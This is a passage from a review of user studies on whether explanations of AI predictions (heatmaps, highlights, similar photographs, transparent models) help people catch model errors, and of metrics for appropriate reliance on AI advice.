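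The fourth experiment tested the first explanation and removed the second by not having its 800 participants guess the model's prediction. All used the two-feature model, either clear or as a black box. Half saw a red warning above the two odd apartments that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. One was the invented apartment described earlier, and the other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

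Without the warning, people with the clear model again stayed closer to its inflated prices (p < 0.001 for both apartments), so anchoring on an earlier guess can't be the only cause. The warning led people to set their own estimates further from the model's price, and it removed the clear model's disadvantage for the larger apartment (p = 0.996). For the smaller apartment, a reduced disadvantage may have remained, though the gap was not significant (p = 0.101).

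These results fit the overload account but don't prove it. The clear model in the fourth experiment displayed only three numbers, which is a small amount of information to be overloaded by. The price may instead have looked justified because people could see the arithmetic, with three bathrooms at $350,000 each adding up to $1.05 million. The warning could have helped in that case too, because it also told people to take the unusual layout into account. Asking participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had would help distinguish the two accounts.

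### Highlights on toxic comments

In the apartment experiments, the model was more accurate than the people on ordinary cases, so an explanation could have improved their estimates just by persuading them to agree with the model. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, designed their experiment to rule this out. They argue that useful explanations must lead people to overturn a model's mistakes more often than they reject its correct predictions, and that this can be observed only if the model makes many mistakes.

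The researchers chose 96 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, deliberately including many that the model had misclassified, and had 108 people judge whether each was toxic. Another 480 people each read 48 of the comments and predicted what share of the judges had found each one toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. When checked against the 108 people's judgements, the model was right about the range for only 37.5 per cent of the comments, and so was less accurate than people without help. The explanations highlighted in red the passages that the model had classified as toxic.

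| What people saw with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 |

Seeing the model's prediction made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights changed neither agreement nor accuracy. Highlighting only the most telling passage, or only individual toxic words, did no better. The one clear benefit of highlights was that they saved people the extra time they otherwise spent weighing the prediction.

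Highlights did change which mistakes people made. When people saw highlights without a prediction, they missed 35.3 per cent of toxic comments, up from 27.6 per cent without highlights, and called 13.3 per cent of harmless comments toxic, down from 17.9 per cent. They had become more reluctant to call a comment toxic but no better at recognising one. With a toxic comment as the signal, these averages give a c that rises from 0.16 to 0.37 and a d′ that stays at about 1.5. Carton and colleagues suspect that people concentrated on the passages highlighted in red and skipped the rest, which sometimes contained toxic language that the model had missed. A "not toxic" prediction usually came with little or no highlighting, and participants were less inclined to question the lack of highlights than to dispute the highlighted words.

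### Judging one prediction and choosing among four

A person who sees one prediction with one explanation may look for reasons to agree with it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) therefore used two tasks to evaluate explanations of image classifiers. In the agreement task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions about the same picture and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers hid the category names so that people couldn't answer from the names and ignore the explanations.

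They ran 19 studies with 50 people each and tested four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet matches parts of a picture to "prototypes", small patches from training images, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree. Most of the pictures showed birds from 200 species, which few participants could have told apart. The table shows the results of the agreement task, with sensitivities calculated from the group averages.

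| Method and pictures | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust even incorrect predictions. But they had no group that judged predictions without explanations, because the category names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for its judgments. The low sensitivities are still informative, but the experiment cannot show that explanations increased people's trust.

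In the distinction task with Grad-CAM, people picked the right explanation out of four 71.2 per cent of the time when the model had classified the bird correctly. When the model was wrong, they did so only 26.4 per cent of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. With BagNet, the figures were 45.6 and 32.0 per cent.

Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four options the model had predicted. With Grad-CAM, people identified the prediction 69.2 per cent of the time when it was right and 53.6 per cent when it was wrong, so the heatmaps apparently gave them some idea of the model's answer. That helps people find the correct answer only when the model is right, which may explain why Grad-CAM's scores were so different. With BagNet, the model's prediction is by design the option whose heatmap is reddest overall, yet people identified it only about half the time even when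 it was right, probably because the four heatmaps looked too much alike.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 per cent more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 per cent more accurate for a high-risk one.

### Small samples, weak explanations or unsuitable tasks

Small samples could hide a real benefit. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative studies reported no power analysis, which calculates how many participants are needed to detect an effect of a given size. Carton and colleagues did report one. With 80 people per group, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of five percentage points in accuracy, or about 0.44 standard deviations. Haag's pooled estimate of the advantage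 of explanations over AI-only advice was 0.09 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting an effect that small, an experiment would need about 1,900 people per group, so the toxicity experiment rules out a large benefit from highlights but not a slight one.

In the apartment experiments, transparency made people worse at noticing mistakes, and the effect was statistically significant, so low power does not explain it. But the experiments covered only a few mistakes. The thousands of participants all judged the same two or three odd apartments, each with too many bathrooms for its bedrooms. Adding more participants would not show whether transparency also hides other kinds of mistake.

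The explanations may also have contained little that could help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanations in two earlier experiments. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added almost no useful information to what they already had. Explanations did help people spot deceptive texts, but an ideal user would have gained considerably more. The first task might therefore benefit from better explanations, while people doing the second may need help using the ones they have. Explanations can also differ in how clearly they reveal an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people overrelied less on the AI when the explanation made its mistake more obvious. Buçinca and colleagues' participants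 rejected more wrong answers when they could compare a plate of food with similar plates.

The tasks may have limited what explanations could do. Carton and colleagues point out that offensive words in a comment are easy to find, but that it is hard to predict how other people will react to them, and highlights give no information about that. Most participants in HIVE knew nothing about birds, so they could not check a heatmap against their own knowledge. The researchers had also simplified the two prototype methods to make them manageable. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and grouped the prototypes by category, so participants did not follow the process these models use to reach a decision. It also argues that the detailed ratings are unreliable. This criticism applies to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but it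 does not explain the poor results with heatmaps.

More recent evidence makes it less likely that these early results were due only to how the studies were designed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered once after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, 33.7 per cent of their answers were correct before the explanation and the same share were correct after it. When the prediction was right, the share went from 64.8 to 62.0 per cent. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Expertise does not seem to be enough to make explanations helpful either. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, dermatologists judging skin lesions were no more accurate when the AI's advice came with an explanation than when it did not.

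## Explanation designs that helped people reject wrong predictions

A heatmap shows which parts of a picture a classifier relied on, but people who don't know what a bee-eater looks like can't tell whether those parts support the label "bee-eater". Photographs of known bee-eaters give them something to compare the picture with. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested both kinds of explanation on the same pictures.

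### Similar photographs or heatmaps

The 320 online participants saw photographs, each with a label from a neural network called ResNet-34 and the network's confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects, and the others judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. For each collection, one group saw only the label and the confidence. Two groups also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the areas that keep the network's confidence highest. A fourth group also saw the three training photographs from the predicted category that the network represented as most similar to the picture. The last group also saw decoy heatmaps from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object in any picture and has no access to the classifier.

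Each group had 30 to 35 people. The table covers ordinary photographs, half of which the classifier had labelled correctly.

| What people saw | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Also Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
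| Also Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Also decoy heatmap | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Also three similar photographs | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs were the only explanation that improved both measures. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.58 with them and 1.34 with confidence alone. Everyone, including the confidence-only group, saw a definition and three random photographs of the predicted category before each question. The small gain therefore came from adding similar photographs to the random ones.

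Nguyen and colleagues also tested pictures they had altered almost invisibly to make the classifier fail, so that two thirds of all the labels were wrong. Over the whole ImageNet test, people shown similar photographs judged 76.1 per cent of the labels correctly, against 72.4 per cent for people shown only the classifier's confidence. The researchers report a significant advantage over Grad-CAM and the decoys, but not over confidence alone. Haag's pooled estimate for example-based explanations also suggests any average gain is small.

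People shown decoy heatmaps scored 72.1 per cent, close to the 72.6 with Grad-CAM and 73.9 with Extremal Perturbation. So what the real heatmaps showed about the classifier helped very little here. They often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right. Similar photographs could expose a mistake more directly. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the lorikeets in the photographs had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

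With dogs, the same kind of explanation made people accept more labels, both correct and wrong. The classifier tended to confuse breeds that look nearly identical, so the photographs of the wrong breed were convincing. On the altered dog pictures, people caught the most errors without an explanation.

### Matching parts of photographs

A bird can resemble the predicted species overall and still differ in one telling detail. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built a classifier that compares details and can show people which ones it compared. It works in four steps:

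1. It compares the new photograph as a whole with every training photograph and keeps the 50 most similar.
2. It divides each photograph into a grid of 49 patches and matches patches of the new photograph to patches of each candidate, ideally beak to beak and wing to wing. It keeps five matched pairs per candidate.
3. It ranks the 50 candidates again by how similar those five pairs are.
4. The top 20 candidates vote, and the most common category among them becomes the label. If 14 of the 20 are juncos, the classifier answers "junco" with 70 per cent confidence.

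The researchers made two versions of the matching step. CHM-Corr uses a separate neural network that finds corresponding points in two pictures, then keeps the five most similar pairs among the patches that matter most. EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance, which treats one photograph's patches as piles of earth and looks for the cheapest way to move them onto the other's. The distance between two photographs is

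d = Σ d(i, j) · f(i, j)

where d(i, j) is how much patch i of one photograph differs from patch j of the other, and f(i, j) is how much "earth" the cheapest plan moves between them. The sum covers only the five pairs with the largest flows.

In one example, a classifier that compared only whole photographs labelled an ibex "parachute" because the clouds and blue sky behind it resembled those in parachute pictures. CHM-Corr matched mostly the animal's features and labelled the photograph correctly.

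The explanation shows up to five photographs from the winning category, with boxes around the matched patches. These comparisons helped produce the label, so the explanation is more faithful than a heatmap computed afterwards. But it leaves out any photographs that counted towards another category.

About 60 online participants per method each judged 30 labels, half of them wrong. One group saw only a label and confidence from ResNet-50, a larger version of the network in the 2021 study. Another saw the nearest photographs from a classifier that compares only whole images and chooses a label by a vote among the 20 nearest. The remaining groups saw explanations from CHM-Corr or EMD-Corr, with or without the boxes, so the effect of the boxes could be measured separately.

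On ImageNet, people without explanations did best, with 81.6 per cent correct, compared with 78.9 per cent for EMD-Corr, 77.2 for CHM-Corr and 75.8 for the nearest photographs. Removing the boxes made no significant difference. The classifiers labelled one tow truck "cab". All six people who saw no explanation rejected the label, but three of the six who saw matched photographs accepted it. The overall comparison is not entirely fair, since the classifiers made different mistakes and ResNet-50's may have been easier to spot.

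The results differed for CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species that few lay people can tell apart. Nguyen and colleagues report some of the split figures below, and the others can be calculated from each group's accuracy and overall acceptance rate.

| What people saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 1.05 |
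| Nearest photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 1.35 |
| EMD-Corr, no boxes | 92.9% | 35.4% | 64.1% | 1.09 |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 1.04 |
| CHM-Corr, no boxes | 92.7% | 38.8% | 65.7% | 1.17 |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 1.17 |

The boxes significantly raised accuracy for both versions. People with and without boxes used the same classifier and saw the same kind of confidence score, so these can't explain the gain. But the boxes also led people to reject more correct labels, and people's ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones hardly changed, so the boxes mainly made people more willing to reject labels.

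The researchers suggest this may be because some boxes marked background or other uninformative patches, which made people doubt the classifier in general. The doubt was sometimes justified. When the classifiers mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher, all three people who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected the label, while all four who saw the nearest photographs accepted it. At other times, people rejected a correct label because the bird's distinguishing feature, such as a field sparrow's belly stripes, was hidden in the picture.

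### Photographs of the rivals

Five photographs of Caspian terns may persuade someone that a bird is a Caspian tern if they don't know how many other terns look similar. *PCNN* ("probable-class nearest neighbours"; Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with one photograph from each of the classifier's five most probable species. If one of the other species looks more like the bird, the user has a specific reason to reject the label.

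A rival species can help in this way only if the true species is among those shown, and it usually is. The bird classifier the researchers started from had the right species in its top five for 97.5 per cent of test photographs, including about four fifths of those it labelled wrongly.

The researchers also used the rivals to improve the classifier. A second neural network compares the new photograph with the nearest one from each probable species and estimates how likely they are to show the same species. Multiplying this estimate by the classifier's original confidence gives a new ranking. In one case, the classifier gave indigo bunting 57 per cent, blue grosbeak 24 and the correct species, lazuli bunting, 16. The second network's scores were 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98, so the products were 0, 0.09 and 0.16, and lazuli bunting moved to the top. Re-ranking raised accuracy on the bird photographs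 from 85.8 to 88.6 per cent.

Sixty volunteers from the researchers' university then each judged 30 of the improved classifier's labels, about half of which were wrong. The 33 people who saw five photographs of the predicted species rejected 22.3 per cent of the wrong labels, while the 27 who saw one photograph from each of five species rejected 49.3 per cent. The second group also accepted fewer of the correct labels, 79.8 per cent compared with 91.0 per cent, but its overall accuracy was higher, at 64.6 per cent compared with 54.6 per cent.

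Unlike the boxes, the photographs of rival species seem to have helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, as well as making them readier to reject. Calculated from the averages, d′ was 0.58 with photographs of one species and 0.82 with photographs of five. But nobody judged the labels without an explanation, so adding rival species may only have undone harm caused by showing photographs of just one. In the 2022 study, people with no explanation rejected 41 per cent of wrong bird labels and accepted 90 per cent of right ones, which is a better d′ than either group had here. The comparison is rough because they had passed a screening test and saw six sample photographs of the predicted species before each question.

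The role of confidence scores is also unclear. Nguyen and colleagues write that they hid the scores, but their sample screens include them. If both groups saw the scores, the scores cannot easily explain the difference between the groups. But we still don't know whether the rivals would improve on a label with a good confidence score.

### Heatmaps that locate a fault

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from a task that consists mostly of finding the right place in an image. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 workers with quality-control experience at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing or wrongly fitted component. The workers could always see a reference picture of a faultless board.

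An AI system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100 by comparing its photograph with photographs of faultless boards. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Of the workers, 26 also saw a heatmap showing where the board differed most from the faultless ones, and the other 22 saw only the score. Both groups saw the same scores, so the AI's confidence cannot account for any difference between the groups.

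| | Factory workers: score only | Factory workers: score and heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that people catch and the share of sound items that they pass. The few faulty boards therefore count as much as the many sound ones.

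With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more of the AI's right answers and overruled more of its wrong ones, so a general shift towards accepting or rejecting its answers can't explain the result. They spent about five seconds on each board, no longer than without heatmaps. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with crowd workers, who lacked the factory workers' expertise, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 in the factory.

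A worker who sees a bright spot on a heatmap can compare that component with the reference picture and tell within seconds whether the prediction is right. Lay people looking at a heatmap of a bird have no similar way to check. Whether people can verify an explanation may matter more than whether it is a heatmap or a set of examples.

But the AI made only five mistakes on the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. Overruling 96.9 per cent of the mistakes instead of 86.4 per cent therefore means that each worker caught about half a mistake more on average. Each worker also followed the AI on about ten more boards where it was right, so most of the benefit came from workers overruling fewer correct verdicts. A clearer display of the AI's verdict might have achieved some of that, since workers without a heatmap had to interpret a bare number. All 48 workers judged the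 same five mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would do with other kinds.

Senoner and colleagues also asked 113 American radiologists whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Radiologists who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps followed more of the AI's right answers but overruled fewer of its wrong ones. They did not find more lesions, but their balanced accuracy improved because they raised fewer false alarms about healthy lungs. The AI again made only five mistakes, so the difference in mistakes overruled is about a third of an X-ray per radiologist and may be due to chance. Still, this experiment gives no evidence that heatmaps helped experts catch errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the wider medical literature, also found that displaying explanations and uncertainty had both positive and negative effects.

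### When most predictions are right

The bird classifiers were right about 83 to 89 per cent of the time on ordinary test photographs, but the researchers chose the pictures so that about half the labels were wrong. This gives a precise measure of how well people catch errors. It also rewards people who become more suspicious for any reason, because even a random rejection is right about half the time. If most of the labels shown were right, most random rejections would be mistakes.

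The table shows estimates of how accurate people would have been at each classifier's real error rate, calculated from how often they accepted correct labels and rejected wrong ones.

| What people saw with the bird label | Accuracy in the experiment | Estimated accuracy at the real error rate | Accuracy from accepting every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 65.5% | 83.0% | 85.8% |
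| Nearest photographs | 64.8% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| CHM-Corr, no boxes | 65.7% | 83.6% | 83.3% |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 69.7% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| Five photographs of the predicted species | 54.6% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| One photograph from each of five species | 64.6% | 76.3% | 88.6% |

The two displays with the best results in their experiments now rank worst. CHM-Corr's boxes would improve accuracy only if the classifier were right less than about 69 per cent of the time, and the rival species would do so only if it were right less than about 71 per cent of the time. The nearest photographs now rank best, although they appeared useless or harmful in the experiment.

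The same reversal appears in the 2021 dog data. When half the labels were wrong, people shown similar photographs scored 56.7 per cent and those shown confidence alone scored 58.3. Nguyen and colleagues then weighted the results to match how often each kind of picture occurs in the full collection, and people shown similar photographs had the highest score of any group, at 82.9 per cent. The main reason is that they accepted 97.5 per cent of the correct, high-confidence labels, which make up 71 per cent of the collection, while people shown confidence alone accepted 86.7 per cent.

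These estimates hold only if people would behave the same way when errors are rarer, which is doubtful. Participants had already seen in the practice and screening questions that the classifier was often wrong. People who saw fewer mistakes would probably reject fewer labels, with or without an explanation, which could reduce both the losses in the table and the number of errors caught.

Making people more suspicious of predictions can still be worthwhile if missing an error is much worse than making a needless check. At the classifier's real error rate, CHM-Corr's boxes would be worthwhile if the benefit of catching an extra error were more than about 2.3 times the harm of rejecting a right answer. For the rival species, the threshold is about 3.2. Screening for a serious disease could easily meet that condition. But if a display only makes people more willing to reject predictions, as the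 boxes seem to have done, telling them to be more careful might work just as well.

The choice of test pictures also affected how useful confidence scores were. In the 2021 study, the researchers balanced the ImageNet photographs so that the classifier was as likely to be confident when wrong as when right. This made the scores almost useless for spotting errors, which put the confidence-only group at a disadvantage. In the full collection, high confidence usually goes with a correct label, so weighting the results by natural frequencies makes the scores useful again for the most part. With this weighting, people shown similar photographs still did about four percentage points better than those shown only confidence scores, so the gain on everyday objects doesn't seem to depend on the misleading scores.

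The factory experiment avoids an artificial error rate, but because the AI was wrong about only 2.5 per cent of the boards, it leaves very few errors to study. At that rate, a worker would have to inspect 1,200 boards to encounter 30 errors, which would take less than two hours at five seconds a board.

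## Relying on advice too much, too little or appropriately

People can follow a model's advice more often without trusting it more, because reliance is an action and trust is an attitude. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), people who saw explanations followed correct advice more often than people who did not, yet both groups rated their trust at about 4.4 out of 7.

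Trust predicts reliance to some extent. In the fact-checking study *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trust ratings accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the AI. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less trust. One of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Appropriate reliance is a standard for judging the action, and researchers disagree about what the standard should be.

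### Answers before and after advice

To separate reliance from mere agreement, Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer before the advice and another after it, and use only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. They calculate two rates:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

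Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Someone who always knew which advice to take would score 1 on both.

In an experiment on diabetes management, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals. The table shows how many of their answers were right after they saw the AI's suggestion.

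| First answer | AI's suggestion | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 281 |
| Right | Wrong | 109 | 94 |
| Right | Right | 1,131 | 62 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | 264 |

RAIR is 200/481, or 42 per cent, from the first row, and RSR is 109/203, or 54 per cent, from the second. People gave up 46 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice and corrected 42 per cent of their wrong answers after right advice, so they showed no sign of telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy still rose from 64.6 to 67.5 per cent, because the AI was right 77.5 per cent of the time. The last two rows, which don't count towards either rate, show that people sometimes change an answer for reasons other than the advice. In 62 cases, someone who was right and saw right advice switched to a wrong answer.

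Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw the words that LIME scored as most important.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
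| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in RAIR was borderline (p = 0.05), and the change in RSR could easily be due to chance. People who saw only the verdict kept 71.9 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice, which Schemmer and colleagues take as evidence that they could recognise wrong advice. But those people also kept 70.4 per cent of their wrong answers after right advice, so they were mostly just reluctant to switch. With highlights, people kept 61.1 per cent of their wrong answers and 69.5 per cent of their right ones, which suggests slightly better judgement.

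The researchers argue that highlights can't simply have made people more compliant, because RSR would then have fallen. The experiment was too small to settle this, since its margin of error includes a nine-point fall in RSR, as large as the rise in RAIR.

The two rates have no set threshold for appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if people with advice outperform both the people alone and the AI alone. Neither group met that standard, because advice did not significantly improve people's performance.

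*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature attributions did, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, but reporting only one rate would have made the examples look clearly helpful or clearly harmful, depending on which rate was chosen.

### How often to follow the AI, and when

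Two people can follow the AI equally often and do very differently, if one of them picks better moments. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure these two sources of error separately. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

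They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and must choose one.

In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions. Sixty are ordinary, and the AI is right on 80 per cent of them. The other 40 are unusual, and the AI is right on only 25 per cent of them.

- Always following the AI would give 58 right answers, and never following it would give 42. The better of the two is the baseline, R₀ = 58.
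- The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the ordinary cases only and gets R = 78 right.
- The person follows the AI 70 times, on 50 ordinary cases and 20 unusual ones, and gets B = 62 right.
- Anyone who followed the AI 70 times could at best get Rₘ = 73 right, by following it on all the ordinary cases and ten unusual ones.

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = 5/20 = 0.25

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = 11/20 = 0.55

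Guo and colleagues would say this person over-relies, because 70 is more than the ideal 60. But following the AI on the wrong cases did more than twice as much damage as following it too often.

Guo and colleagues found a more extreme version of this pattern when they reanalysed the law-school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. If that is typical, making people generally more or less trusting of AI would do little to improve their decisions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should instead help people see where the AI tends to be right.

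The estimates depend on how well researchers can work out what an ideal decision-maker would know. When every case is a different text, a benchmark fitted to the experiment's own data performs almost as well as if it had been given the answers, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held with a cruder benchmark that groups similar cases.

### A sensible choice that turns out wrong

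*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two standards for judging whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that proves right and rejects advice that proves wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice whenever the AI can be expected to do better than they would. The paper gives the example of a person who is right 60 per cent of the time, is unsure of an answer, and accepts the advice of an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time but is wrong in this case. Most experiments would record this as overreliance, although accepting the advice was clearly the sensible choice.

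They also imagine an AI giving the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, the loan officer should have followed the advice on one application and rejected it on the other, even though the officer had no way to tell them apart.

The best strategy depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only how often they and the AI have been right does best by deferring to whichever has been right more often. Someone who can also recognise unusual cases can do better, like a photographer who trusts a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. Someone who knows that an AI rarely gives false alarms can accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones.

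Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard, but it is harder to apply. An experimenter can count right and wrong answers, but has to estimate the expected accuracy of a person and an AI on a given case, as in Guo and colleagues' method. Someone who misjudges their own ability can also follow the strategy in good faith and still do badly. Outcomes remain informative over many cases, because luck tends to average out, but they are a poor basis for blaming one person for one decision.

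### Why explanations make people accept more

People may respond to being given a reason, whatever its content. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the request was small and came with no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 per cent agreed, almost the same as for a real reason.

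Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, compared empty and real explanations in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third saw real ones, which described the calculation and how certain the system was. Four of the ten people in each group with explanations chose the salad, compared with none of the ten without. Trust ratings were also similar for empty and real explanations, and mostly lower without any.

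With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of four to none about one time in eleven. One of the supposedly empty explanations also made a promise, telling people that they would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that poor explanations can also lower people's confidence in a system. Participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human reader.

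Anchoring could also raise acceptance if people see the AI's answer and the case for it before forming their own view. The evidence that the order matters is mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite an experiment in which people decided better when they made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. But the researchers who ran an experiment on predicting re-arrest, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, found no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders.

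Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Fok and Weld describe a film review that praises the special effects and theme before concluding that the film was terrible. If an AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise, a reader who expects the AI to be right will find real evidence for the wrong answer. When the highlights don't fit the AI's answer, people may find it easier to explain away the mismatch than to work out the answer from scratch.

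### Advice about used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how explanations can improve decisions without helping people catch errors. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They received advice from GPT-5.1, a language model that had assessed each car's photographs and specifications together and was right about 12 of the 16 cars. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation, whose fluency may have been persuasive in itself. The researchers separately varied whether people saw a breakdown with one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications.

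| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| No breakdown | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Breakdown | 74.7% | 35.8% |

With explanations, people followed significantly more of the right advice (p = 0.007) and overruled slightly less of the wrong advice, though the second difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points because most of the advice was right. Mishra and colleagues attribute the gain to greater adherence, since they could not detect a difference in how explanations affected people's responses to right and wrong advice. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so they could have missed a small improvement in judgement. Even with both additions, people were right only 66.9 per cent of the time, whereas accepting every verdict would have made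 them right 75 per cent of the time.

The results for the breakdown give clearer evidence of a confirmation effect. The researchers chose cars for which the advice was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the photographs and specifications pointed to the same verdict. When the two agreed, seeing the breakdown raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and cut the share of errors caught from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When they disagreed, seeing it made almost no difference. People apparently treated agreement as independent confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model.

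### Making people think first

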